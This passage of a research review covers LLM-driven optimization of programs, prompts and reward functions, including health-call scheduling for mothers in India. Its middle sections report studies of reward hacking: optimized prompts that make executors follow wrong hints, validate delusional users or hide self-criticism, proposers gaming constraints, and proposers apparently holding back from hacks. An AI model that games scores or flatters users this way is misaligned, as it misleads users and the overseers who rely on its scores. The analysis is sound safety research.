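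Yang and Shi chose tasks where accumulating rules helps, so the gain will be smaller on other tasks. But the experiment shows that when the evaluator's feedback identifies a specific answer, the loop can find and keep that answer even if the model would almost never have produced it without that feedback.

Selection can also bring similar proposers to nearly equal scores. *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026) reports the same search with three proposers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. One task was to choose starting points from which something would spread as widely as possible through a network. When they could choose 20% of the network as starting points, the three winning algorithms reached 60.06%, 60.01% and 60.00% of it. Across both networks and every limit on starting points tested, the scores differed by at most about 3%.

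All three models come from the same company and generation, so they may have started with similar priors. The much more varied models in the study by Zhang and colleagues ended with very different scores, so a shared evaluator doesn't reliably make proposers' scores converge.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies directly tests whether selection removes the proposer's prior. Gurkan and colleagues compared the structures that different models produce, but without selection. The studies with selection compared scores or followed one model's candidates through a search. A direct test would run the same loop with different proposers and compare winning programs that have nearly equal scores.

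Much of the data needed to test this may already exist. Oved and colleagues ran each search method 40 times per task with each of two models, using GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on circle packing and the Heilbronn problem, and GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the three other tasks. The 40 runs with one model would show how much winning programs vary by chance. If the programs from two models differ by clearly more than that, the difference is a leak. Zhang and colleagues have published the candidates from all 15 of their models, but two runs per task are too few to separate a model's tendencies from chance.

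Researchers would need to compare the programs' behavior as well as their code. Two circle-packing programs may use different methods and produce the same arrangement, in which case the model's prior affects only the code. For transaction schedulers, running the selected programs on unfamiliar workloads would show whether the difference matters in practice.

The experiment should also vary the selection pressure. If the reweighting formula holds, equally scored programs from two models should be as easy to tell apart under strong selection as under weak selection. If they became harder to tell apart, selection would be removing more of the prior than the formula predicts.

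## Prompt search: what the optimizer's training adds and withholds

Winning prompts from different proposers are easier to compare than winning programs, because the prompts are short texts in plain English.

A proposer's style also has more influence in prompt search. Renaming a variable in a packing rule doesn't change how it packs, but any word in a prompt may affect the output of the executor, the model that follows the prompt.

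### One arithmetic test, several proposers

In OPRO (Yang et al., 2023), the proposer's prompt at each step lists the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, ordered from worst to best, followed by three sample problems and a request for a new instruction that scores as high as possible. The proposer answers this prompt eight times. The executor then tries each new instruction on a fixed set of about 260 training problems, and the software adds the results to the next prompt. A full run takes 200 steps.

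Yang and colleagues tried several proposers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, with two Google models as executors. For each pair of proposer and executor, the table gives the length of the best instruction and the executor's accuracy with it.

| Proposer | Words, PaLM 2-L as executor | Accuracy | Words, text-bison as executor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L, instruction-tuned | 10 | 80.2% | 48 | 64.4% |
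| PaLM 2-L, pre-trained only | 3 | 79.9% | – | – |
| text-bison | – | – | 6 | 68.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20 | 78.5% | 41 | 66.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15 | 74.5% | 52 | 62.7% |

For comparison, the well-known instruction "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% with PaLM 2-L and 64.4% with text-bison.

The winning prompt from the instruction-tuned PaLM 2-L was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." The pre-trained version produced "Break this down." GPT-3.5 Turbo's prompt recommended "a little bit of arithmetic and a logical approach". The three texts have almost nothing in common, but their accuracies are too close to separate reliably with only 1,319 test problems. The wording of the winning prompt therefore partly reflected the proposer's style.

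Yang and colleagues describe the PaLM instructions as concise and the GPT ones as long and detailed. The 48-word instruction doesn't fit that pattern, and each entry in the table is a single instruction, chosen for its test accuracy. So the figures are better evidence that proposers differ than evidence of any model family's style.

General ability didn't predict how the models ranked at writing instructions. GPT-4 did best of three models on the paper's route-planning puzzles, but the arithmetic instructions it wrote ranked last with both of the models that followed them.

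Style can affect the score because executors are sensitive to wording. With PaLM 2-L, "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, and a sentence that combined it with "step by step" scored 49.4%, worse than either phrase alone. A proposer that tends to write "together" would therefore start at a disadvantage with this executor, and selection would have to remove that tendency.

Some of the style comes from the starting text. The pre-trained PaLM 2-L started from "The answer is" and kept producing similar openers, such as "Here you go:".

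### How little early proposers learned from mistakes

OPRO's proposer sees only scores and a few sample problems. Other methods also show the proposer the executor's wrong answers, ask it to explain what went wrong, and then ask for a better prompt. *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the explanations depended on the mistakes. GPT-4 was the proposer, and Llama-2-70B was one of the executors. Half of the comparison used fake mistakes, made by reversing the executor's answers, instead of real ones.

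On three of four tasks, the search did about as well with the fake mistakes as with the real ones. On the fourth, object counting, it did slightly worse with the fake ones. GPT-4 gave similar explanations whatever the errors were, and Ma and colleagues suspect it was drawing on what it already knew about the task. In the reweighted-prior view, the feedback barely moved the proposer away from its prior.

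Smaller models often failed even to match the stock phrase "Let's think step by step". *Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024) repeated the arithmetic experiment with each model as both proposer and executor. Gemini-Pro's best instruction scored 76.9%, compared with 71.3% for the stock phrase, but Mistral 7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B all failed to match it. Llama-2-70B settled on "The correlation is present", which has nothing to do with arithmetic, and scored 28.0%, compared with 39.4% for the stock phrase. Llama-2-7B found the same instruction but gained five points.

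Llama-2-13B's final accuracy also varied with the request given to the proposer, from 10.4% to 31.2% across four versions. Each model both wrote the instructions and followed them, so the results don't show whether the small models were poor at writing or at following them.

### How GEPA works

GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced, gives the proposer far more to learn from. It keeps a pool of prompts, which at first contains only the user's own, and repeats these steps:

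1. The software picks a prompt from the pool.
2. The executor uses it on a small batch of training tasks. The software records the executor's reasoning and answers, the scores, and any written feedback, such as an error message from a compiler.
3. The proposer reads the prompt and these records, works out which instructions helped or hurt, and writes a revised prompt.
4. The executor repeats the same batch with the revised prompt. If the average score doesn't rise, the software discards the revision.
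5. If it does rise, the executor runs the revised prompt on a separate set of validation tasks, and the software adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation tasks.

The first step doesn't simply pick the best prompt so far. It uses a Pareto frontier, which here means the prompts that have the top score on at least one validation task, minus any that another prompt matches or beats everywhere. The chance of picking a prompt is proportional to the number of tasks on which it leads. Here is an invented example with three prompts and four tasks:

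| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 50% |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 25% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 25% |

A greedy loop would always revise prompt B, because it has the best average. GEPA also revises C, which is poor overall but contains something that works on task 4. On four benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, GEPA's selection rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the prompt with the best average.

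GEPA's prompts are much longer than OPRO's. For one step in a question-answering system, the user's prompt was only an instruction to turn a question and a summary into a search query. GEPA's version ran to about a page and included the advice that if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question asks about the wider region, the query should name the region. Repeating the fake-mistake test with GEPA would show how much of this advice comes from the executor's runs and how much the proposer would have written anyway.

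Small models can now serve as proposers. With Qwen3-8B as both proposer and executor, GEPA raised the average over six benchmarks from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning on the same model reached 48.9 with several times as many runs, although it did better on competition mathematics. When Agrawal and colleagues used Qwen3-8B's prompts unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini, its average rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts that GEPA had optimized for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Both the models and the search method had improved since 2024, so it's unclear which contributed more to the small model's success.

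A stronger proposer often helps, but not always. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) improved prompt search results by 11.5% when they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the proposer, and by 6.1% when they upgraded the model that judged the outputs. But *P^2O* (2026) describes a case in which a stronger teacher didn't write more useful prompts for a small executor, Qwen3-4B, and attributes this to whether the executor can absorb the behaviour a prompt specifies.

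### When the best prompt wins by luck

GEPA's gains also depend on the task. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) tested GEPA in October with two newer executors, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen and from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek. On HotpotQA, where the model must combine facts from several passages, neither improved, and for Qwen, GEPA returned the starting prompt unchanged. Giummarra and colleagues suggest that these models already do much of what they would learn from a HotpotQA prompt.

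For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, GEPA did choose a new prompt. It scored 1.3 points higher than the original on 100 validation questions, then 0.8 points lower on new ones, a difference that chance could explain. The standard error of a difference on the validation questions was 1.8 points, and GEPA had compared nine candidates. If all nine were equally good, the luckiest would be expected to look better by roughly

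1.8 × √(2 ln 9) = 3.8 points.

This formula is approximate, and a simulation gave a typical value of 2.6. By either estimate, a lead of 1.3 points is no evidence that the new prompt was better. When scores are this close, the proposer's prior matters more than the score.

### Three tests with exploitable scores

In the experiments so far, a higher score was meant to reflect a better result. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, instead ran GEPA on scores they had deliberately made exploitable, to see what the proposers would do.

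| Test | Task | What the proxy score rewards | What the designers want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions, half of which contain a hint at a wrong answer | The hinted answer if there is a hint, otherwise the correct one | The correct answer every time |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to a user who asks about a delusional idea | Agreement if past chats show that the user trusts AI uncritically, otherwise a sensible reply | A sensible reply to everyone |
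| Word Chain | Link two words through common phrases, then criticize each link | Short chains that a grader accepts after reading the criticism | Good links and honest criticism |

In one example from Hinted MMLU, the question is who Zeus' father was. The correct answer is Cronus, but code above the question appears to accept only the letter for Apollo. The six types of hint also included a user's stated opinion and a black square beside one option.

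The flaw in Word Chain is less obvious. The language model that grades the links also reads the executor's self-criticism. If the executor admits that "down nowhere" is hardly a common phrase, the grader is more likely to reject that link, and one rejected link reduces the score to zero. An executor can therefore score higher by praising its own work.

The executor was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model. The proposers were the frontier models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each proposer had three runs on Targeted Sycophancy, three on Word Chain, and three for each type of hint. At each revision, the proposer received ten of the executor's answers with their proxy scores. Biddulph and Carroll separately measured the true reward, meaning how well the answers served the designers' aims.

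### Proposers that held back

With GEPA's ordinary instructions, the proposers often failed to produce prompts that exploited the score. In both Targeted Sycophancy and Word Chain, only one of nine runs found prompts that made the executor hack more than 60% of the time. Biddulph and Carroll report that the proposers "seemed reluctant to suggest reward hacking" and think alignment training is the likely cause.

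They then added a paragraph explicitly asking for hacks to the proposer's instructions. The proposer had to include any strategy that maximized the score, whether or not it was a hack. In the same paragraph, they explained that the environment was simulated, that nobody would be harmed, and that they would use any exploit to fix the score before training a model on it.

Two further versions used a teacher, a copy of the executor already trained with reinforcement learning on the same score. One showed the proposer the teacher's answers, and the other also showed the teacher's reasoning. The table gives the change in the final proxy score (from 0 to 1) with each successive addition.

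| Test | Asking for hacks | Adding the teacher's answers | Adding the teacher's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | +0.060 | −0.015 | +0.005 |
| Targeted Sycophancy | +0.045 | +0.044 | +0.036 |
| Word Chain | +0.059 | +0.177 | −0.112 |

Asking for hacks raised the score in all three tests, but only the gain in Hinted MMLU is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. That test had 54 runs per version, while the other two had nine each, too few to detect an effect of this size reliably. The Hinted MMLU gain of 0.060 is an average over all questions, so if it came entirely from the half with hints, the score on those questions rose by 0.12.

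If reluctance explains the difference, a value leaked into the result by omission. The proposers could write hacks, and the evaluator would have rewarded them, but the proposers wrote fewer until they were told that hacks were acceptable. This isn't a test for a leak as defined earlier, because the researchers changed the proposer's instructions and kept the same models. It still shows that the result depended on something other than the evaluator and the proposer's ability.

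The proposer made the loop safer by leaving out the hack, because optimizing against the flawed scores generally made the executor hack more and lowered the true reward. Users would get a somewhat lower proxy score but a better-behaved model.

The proposer's restraint also hid flaws in the score. Suppose an engineer runs a prompt search to check whether a score is safe to use for training. If the proposer notices a loophole and leaves it alone, the engineer may conclude that there isn't one. Reinforcement learning could then find the loophole, because it strengthens whatever behaviour the score rewards. In two of the three tests, reinforcement learning reached a higher proxy score than any prompt did.

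### Were the proposers reluctant, or did they miss the hacks?

The proposers' failure to find the hacks could also explain these numbers. The best evidence is from Word Chain, where Biddulph and Carroll first asked for hacks and then added the teacher's answers. The answers raised the score by another 0.177, three times the gain from asking. The proposers already had permission to use hacks, so they probably still lacked information. It isn't obvious from ten scored answers that the grader reads the self-criticism.

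Hinted MMLU, the easier test, supports the same conclusion. Its hints contain the answer, so the hack is hard to miss, and 603 of 632 prompts across all versions described it. Proposers that firmly objected to hacking would have left it out of these prompts too.

Reluctance fits other parts of the data better. In Hinted MMLU, the teacher's answers added nothing, which suggests that the proposers already knew the hack, yet asking for it still raised the score. A model might also object more to some hacks than to others. Telling an executor to copy an answer from a tag is much less serious than telling it to confirm a frightened user's belief that someone has planted a listening device in their body.

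The experiment can't settle the question because the added paragraph contained both permission and a warning that the score might have flaws to look for. A cleaner design would give some proposers only the warning and others only the permission. Researchers could also read the proposers' reasoning to see whether they noticed a hack and left it out.

A low score doesn't always mean that the proposer held back, because the executor sometimes fails to follow the prompt. In one type of hinted question, the hack was to repeat an answer from earlier in the conversation, but the user's message warned against relying on it. The optimized prompts told the executor to ignore the warning, and it didn't always do so. When Biddulph and Carroll deleted the warning, the score of one such prompt rose from 0.69 to 0.87.

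The *PrefPO* experiments show that frontier models will game a score without being told to. Singhal and colleagues used GPT-5 to rewrite 148 prompts whose constraints software can check, such as a minimum length. A language-model judge flagged 86% of the prompts from an existing method, TextGrad, for gaming the criteria, and 37% of those from their own method, PrefPO. For example, when the user had asked for at least 50 sentences, a rewritten prompt required exactly 65.

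The judge flagged 12.8% of the original prompts too, so the absolute rates are probably too high. These hacks are also mild, since a text of 65 sentences does satisfy the request, and GPT-5 may not have classed them as cheating. If proposers are reluctant to hack, they are probably reluctant only when they recognize something as a hack. The search procedure also matters, because the same model produced less than half as many flagged prompts under one method as under the other.

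### How openly the prompts describe the hack

A proposer in GEPA can change the executor's behaviour only through the prompt. If a successful strategy is new to the executor, the prompt usually has to explain it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's best prompt for Word Chain told the executor to confidently declare every link valid and never express doubt. The executor then failed to give honest criticism in 92% of its answers. The proxy score was 0.63, but the true reward was only 0.24.

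Reinforcement learning instead changes the model's weights, which people can't read. Overseers can still read the reasoning that a trained model writes before it answers, so Biddulph and Carroll compared that reasoning with the prompts. For cases in which the executor had hacked, they asked GPT-5 whether the prompt, or the trained model's reasoning, stated the strategy.

Among the Word Chain runs that hacked most often, prompts written after a request for hacks stated the hacking strategy in 93% of cases, while the reasoning of the reinforcement-trained models stated it in 1%. Ordinary GEPA is a fairer comparison, because proposers asked for hacks would naturally describe them. Only one ordinary run hacked this often, and it stated the strategy in 32% of cases.

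A single run can't show whether proposers describe hacks less openly when nobody has asked for hacks. If they do, reluctance would have a second drawback, because the hacks that got through would be harder to spot.

The advantage over reinforcement learning is smaller in Targeted Sycophancy and depends on which model judges. GPT-5 found the strategy in about 45% of the reasoning texts from the models that hacked most. Biddulph and Carroll estimate, from a sample judged again by Claude Opus 5, that Opus would find it in about 75%. The two judges disagreed on 18% of the reasoning texts but only 4% of the prompts. A prompt gives direct orders, while a model may mention in its reasoning that the user trusts AI and then agree with the user without connecting the two.

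The choice of tests also favours prompts. Biddulph and Carroll picked hacks that a model can carry out without reasoning, so the trained models had little need to write them down. A complicated exploit in a coding task usually requires reasoning, which is more likely to reveal it. Biddulph and Carroll also used only one executor.

### Editing the hack out

Because the strategy is written in the prompt, someone can delete it. Biddulph and Carroll gave Gemini 3 Pro the optimized prompts and a description of the hack, and told it to remove every instruction that would cause the hack. One prompt for Targeted Sycophancy told the executor to sort users by how much they trusted AI, validate the beliefs of the trusting ones and gently correct the rest. After editing, only the instruction to gently correct users remained, and it applied to everyone.

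They also tried an editor that didn't know the specific hack and received only a general definition of exploiting a loophole. In Hinted MMLU and Targeted Sycophancy, it did about as well. In Word Chain, it barely helped:

| Word Chain prompt | Hacking rate | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized by GEPA | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Edited by a model that knew the hack | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Edited by a model that had only a general definition | 0.43 | 0.41 |

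The uninformed editor left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique", which look like harmless formatting rules. They count as a hack only because the user's message asks for criticism, and the editor hadn't seen that message. Anyone editing such prompts therefore needs to know what users asked for as well as what a hack looks like.

Long prompts make this work harder because many of their instructions don't raise the score. Biddulph and Carroll had a model repeatedly remove pieces and score what was left. In every test, this cut the prompts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the score, and the shorter versions still stated the hack. An editor then has less to read, and each remaining line is more likely to matter.

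### Prompts that work by hints

Even the informed editor left a quarter of the Word Chain answers without honest criticism, perhaps partly because a prompt can encourage a hack without describing it. Biddulph and Carroll found a few such prompts. In most of them, the editor had removed the main instruction but left traces of it. One called the executor "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", and the executor copied the script's answer more often. Another recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which led the executor to support delusions with pseudoscience.

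Contradictory rules had a similar effect. In an early version of Word Chain, some prompts banned weak links and also required every chain to be three words long. When the executor didn't find a good three-word chain, it typically used a weak link without disclosing it, although neither rule mentioned hiding anything.

A prompt also doesn't need to include an instruction for a fault that the executor already has. In that early version, the executor rarely criticized its own work whatever the prompt said, so telling it not to would not have helped the proposers.

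Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would notice the odd instructions in their examples and remove them. But noticing that an instruction is odd is easier than predicting its effect. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score so that it searched for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail. The winning prompt was an ordinary request to answer a question in a set format, with a few facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins mixed in. It cut the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 76% to 10%, because the model ended most of its answers with the placeholder from the format instructions instead of a number.

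## Reward design: what the model fills in when the goal is incomplete

In reward design, the language model writes a reward function, and a second system learns to maximize it. The function affects the result indirectly, through whatever behaviour the second system finds to raise the reward, whereas a packing rule simply does what its code specifies. The language model may never receive any information about that behaviour.

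Suppose someone asks a language model for a reward function that teaches a simulated robot to run, but doesn't say how upright the robot should stay or how much energy it may use. The model has to choose a weight for each, since leaving one out sets its weight to zero. The learner then trains on the reward with those weights for millions of steps.

### Eureka

*EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for most later work. It gave GPT-4 a short task description and the simulator's source code, which shows what a reward can refer to, such as the distance between a fingertip and an object. In each of five rounds, GPT-4 wrote 16 rewards, and software trained a robot on each one and scored the result with a fixed measure of success that the benchmark's designers had chosen. The best reward went into the next round's prompt.

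That prompt also contained training statistics, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection. These statistics include the value of each reward term at several points in training, so the model can, for example, rescale or replace a term that never changes. Without these statistics, the average score on one of the two benchmarks fell by 28.6%.

Eureka's rewards matched or beat human-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The human-written rewards were a strong baseline because the researchers who designed the tasks wrote them.

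On one benchmark, Ma and colleagues found that Eureka's rewards were mostly only weakly correlated with the human-written ones, and the correlations were weaker on harder tasks. A few of Eureka's rewards were negatively correlated with the human-written ones and still worked much better. Very different rewards can therefore satisfy the same measure of success, which gives the model a lot of freedom in whatever that measure doesn't cover.

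One of the paper's examples contains a mistake that could easily go unnoticed. In a reward for turning an object in a robot hand, the model added a term named "angular velocity penalty", which applies above a speed of 0.5. But the formula makes the penalty shrink as the speed rises, from 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 to 0.007 at a speed of 1.5, so the reward hardly discourages fast spinning. The mistake would show up in the measure of success only if fast spinning made the robot fail.

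People can supply what the measure leaves out. In one experiment, a person replaced the training statistics with written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. The humanoid then ran a little more slowly but more stably, and a large majority of 20 viewers preferred the new gait.

### Reward design since Eureka

*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on Eureka's approach. It keeps the five best rewards found so far and uses the model to invent new terms, stabilize the best reward, and combine two good ones. With Qwen3-Max as the proposer throughout, *R2E* averaged 2.49 on six tasks, compared with 1.46 for Eureka, on a scale where a human-written reward scores 1.

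Most of that lead comes from one task, opening a cabinet with a robot arm, where the human reward did so badly that R2E scored about 8.1. On the other five tasks, the averages are 1.36 and 1.13. R2E still looks better, but by much less than in the headline figures.

Both systems depend on a measure of success that people wrote. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a system that does not need one. Its language models write both the performance measures and the rewards from a description of the task. Cardenoso and Caarls report results comparable to Eureka's or better, though the average candidate failed and they needed several runs to find good ones.

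LEARN-Opt is useful when nobody knows how to quantify success, but the same assumption can now shape both the reward and the measure of success. If the model takes "run" to mean only "move forward fast", it may write a reward for speed and then evaluate the robot by its speed.

### Deciding who gets a call

Mistakes of this kind matter more when the reward determines who gets help. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and about 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone some of the women to encourage them to keep listening, but there are too few workers to call them all.

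Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, describe the system that has scheduled these calls. It treats the problem as a restless bandit. A woman counts as engaged in a given week if she listened to a message for more than 30 seconds. Her state can change whether or not anyone calls her, which is why the bandit is called "restless". A call changes the odds that she becomes or stays engaged, and the planner has to choose a fixed number of women to call each week.

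An exact solution is impractical for thousands of women, so the planner gives each woman a priority number, the Whittle index, and calls those with the highest numbers. A woman's index is the smallest bonus reward for not calling her that would make calling and not calling equally good choices.

In a seven-week trial with 23,003 women, this method reduced the loss of engagement by 32% compared with making no calls. Calling women in rotation reduced it by 5%, which could easily be chance. The deployed system later served more than 350,000 mothers.

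Its reward is one point for each week any woman is engaged. Changing the reward changes who gets called. Suppose a call would raise one woman's chance of listening next week from 20% to 50%, and another's from 40% to 60%. Over that week, calling the first woman gains 0.3 points and calling the second gains 0.2, so the first woman gets the call. If the reward counts double for women with low incomes and the second woman is one of them, calling her gains 0.4 points and she gets the call instead.

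### From a sentence to a reward

Health workers' priorities change, and few health workers write code. In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let them state a priority in words. Google's Gemini Pro received this statement and a list of the features recorded for the women who receive calls, such as age, income, schooling and who owns the phone. It wrote a one-line reward function, and software simulated the resulting calls.

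This loop had no measure of success, so the model chose the reward whose distribution of engagement across age, income and other groups seemed to fit the sentence best. That choice guided the next round.

Behari and colleagues tested 16 instructions in simulation, each paired with a human-written reward that the model never saw. On a scale where random calling scores 0 and the human-written reward scores 1, ARMMAN's fixed reward averaged 0.57, the model's first attempts about 0.85, and its final rewards about 0.92.

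The scores seem less reassuring when the rewards are compared. One instruction was to "slightly focus on the oldest" women while still prioritizing everyone. The human-written reward gave 2.1 points for an engaged week from the oldest group and 0.1 for one from anyone else. One of the model's final rewards gave 1.2 and 1, which is arguably closer to "slightly". Final rewards for this instruction scored 0.99 on average, so the score may barely reflect the difference between these readings.

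Another instruction asked the model to infer which women might be hard to reach by phone. The human-written reward favoured women whose husband or family owned the phone. One of the model's first attempts also favoured women who couldn't read and those who preferred evening calls. Only about 6% of the features in its final rewards matched the human choice, yet these rewards averaged 0.92. Behari and colleagues suggest that the model may have found features that correlate with the intended ones. Even so, some women would be called under one reward and not the other.

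### Groups the instruction never mentioned

In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) studied how prioritizing one group affects everyone else. In one simulation, they asked Gemini Pro for a reward that prioritized low-income women. The reward it chose raised engagement among those women but lowered it among highly educated women, whom the instruction hadn't mentioned.

They measured such side effects with the earth mover's distance. For each feature missing from the instruction, they compared the distribution of engagement across its groups under the new reward and under the fixed one. The distance is the share of engagement that has to move between groups to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it moves. For example, if there are three education levels and 10% of all engagement moves from the highest to the lowest, two levels down, the distance is 0.1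 × 2 = 0.2.

The simulations had 2,100 women and 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. The women's features and their behaviour without calls came from real data, but the effects of calls were partly invented because there were too few real calls to estimate those effects well. Verma and colleagues tried 18 instructions that prioritized one or two groups.

They compared two ways of choosing among 20 candidate rewards. In the first, the language model chose, as in the Decision-Language Model. In the second, ordinary software scored each candidate on every objective and picked the one with the highest total.

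| Who chose the reward, and on what basis | Gain for the prioritized groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| The model, given the priority only | 6.8% | 0.302 |
| The model, also told to avoid side effects | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Software, scoring the priority only | 13.1% | 0.316 |
| Software, scoring the priority and side effects | 15.4% | 0.099 |

Telling the model to avoid side effects barely reduced them, and the small drop could be due to chance. It also eliminated the gain for the groups that the instruction was meant to help. Scoring side effects explicitly cut them by about two thirds and kept the gain.

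The model could therefore write rewards with small side effects, but it didn't reliably select those rewards. When the software scored only the priority, the software did no better than the model on side effects. The reweighted-prior view predicts this for anything the score omits.

The comparison favours the software, because Verma and colleagues graded the side effects with the same measure the software had used to make its choice. A small shift is also not always desirable, because someone who asks for help for poor women may be glad if women with little schooling benefit too.

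The model also struggled with groups that the instruction did name. When it had to prioritize two groups, the one that fared worse averaged 5.3% below its level under the fixed reward. When the software chose for the highest combined gain instead, the group that fared worse gained 2.2%.

Prioritizing some women also reduced total engagement, by 6.2% when the model chose. Adding total engagement to the software's objectives limited the loss to 3.9%. A health worker who types one sentence about low-income mothers probably doesn't expect it to reduce total engagement.

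### Has anyone repeated the result?

Later work has used the method without measuring side effects again. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025), for example, uses it to generate 200 rewards for a study of a different problem. The figures in the table therefore come from one team and an early version of Gemini, and current models may well choose better.

The closest follow-up, by an overlapping team, is *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025). It trained Phi-3 Mini, a small open model, to write rewards for the same programme. The training data were 9,500 comparisons in which another language model picked which of two rewards better fitted an instruction.

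When asked to favour "both young and elderly beneficiaries", the model trained with the standard method wrote a reward that gave a bonus of 3 points for being young or old. It also added 2 points for little schooling and 1 for a low income, neither of which was in the instruction.

These additions could change who gets help. Suppose a woman scores 1 point for each week she is engaged, and bonuses apply only in those weeks. An engaged week would score 1 + 3 = 4 points for a young, well-educated woman with a good income, and 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 for a middle-aged woman with little schooling and a low income. The planner would give equal weight to their engagement, although only the first woman belongs to a group named in the instruction.

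Kim and colleagues attribute such additions to accidental correlations in noisy training judgements, since younger women may also tend to have less schooling or income. Their method, which makes the model more cautious when the judgements are uncertain, removed the income bonus but kept one for schooling.

### Ambiguity, assumption or exploitation?

An unwanted result can have at least three causes. Take the instruction "help young mothers first":

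| Cause | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction is ambiguous | "Young" could mean under 20 or under 30 | Ask several health workers to write an exact rule and see whether they agree |
| The model adds an assumption | The reward also favours women with little schooling | Compare it with a human-written reward for the same exact rule |
| The learner exploits the reward | The planner calls only the young mothers who are easiest to persuade | Keep the reward fixed and ask health workers to judge who gets called |

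The Decision-Language Model study gives some evidence of ambiguity because it compares the model's rewards with human-written ones. But it has only one human-written reward for each instruction. When the model interprets the word "slightly" differently from the person who wrote that reward, we can't tell whether the model is unusual or whether ten health workers would have disagreed with each other just as much.

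Kim and colleagues give the clearest example of an added assumption, since the extra bonuses are visible in the code. Ordinary coding mistakes can look like added assumptions. In one example in *Balancing Act*, the request is for young mothers, but the reward selects women who finished between the sixth and ninth grades. The model may have picked the wrong number from the feature list, or the paper may contain a copying error.

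The shifts in *Balancing Act* have several causes. Verma and colleagues attribute them to correlations between features, such as income and education, but they also found shifts in artificial populations whose features they had generated independently. The limited number of calls probably explains much of the shift in those populations. Under the fixed reward, calls go to the women who respond best, so any new priority takes some calls away from them. In these populations, how a woman responded to a call depended on all her features.

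A perfectly faithful reward would therefore cause some shift too. To find out how much the model adds, researchers could write an exact reward by hand and measure its side effects. If the handwritten reward caused a shift of 0.2 and the model's caused 0.3, the model's choices would account for the extra 0.1. *Balancing Act* has no such comparison, but its software found rewards with a shift of only 0.099, so calls and correlations alone didn't make most of the 0.302 shift unavoidable.

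None of these studies isolates the learner's exploitation of the reward. Eureka's training statistics could help, because they show which reward term rises while the success measure stays flat. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) turns this idea into checks that flag faulty rewards during refinement. It also warns that such signals need controls, since a term can stay flat because the learner is weak rather than because the reward is wrong.

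### A moral preference or a filled gap?

A model that adds a bonus for low-income women might reflect a view about fairness. Some evidence suggests that models have such leanings when people ask them directly. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on dividing goods among people. The models favoured the largest total benefit over an equal division unless told to be fair. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) warns that a model's idea of fairness may depend on the wording of the question, which would make such leanings hard to predict.

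The reward-design studies don't show a moral preference. In *Balancing Act*, the model sometimes chose a reward even though another candidate was better for both groups in the instruction. Favoring one group over the other wouldn't explain that choice, so it looks like the model failed to compare the options.

The pattern in the health data also arises without any moral content. It appeared in artificial populations whose features were named only A, B and C, which gave the model no social reason to favour one group over another. Telling the model to avoid unintended shifts didn't reduce them (1.15 without the request and 1.17 with it), but scoring them explicitly reduced them to 0.24.

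A moral preference could still add to these effects. To look for one, researchers could run the experiment twice on the same population, once with the real feature names and once with letters in their place. If the model added a bonus for low income only when that feature was named, the meaning of the name would be the cause. But the bonus could reflect either a view that poor women deserve more help or an assumption that young women tend to be poor. Stating in the prompt that age and income are unrelated in this population would remove the second reason and leave the first.

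## Can the evaluator withstand a capable proposer?

The view that the proposer needs no trust assumes that a high score means a good candidate. Exploits break that assumption.

A proposer may write an exploit by accident, or it may notice a flaw in the evaluator and exploit it knowingly. In either case, selection keeps the exploit because it scores well. Aligning the proposer matters for deliberate exploits but does little to prevent accidental ones, since even a well-meaning model will write some by chance if the search is long enough.

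### Checkers that test only some points

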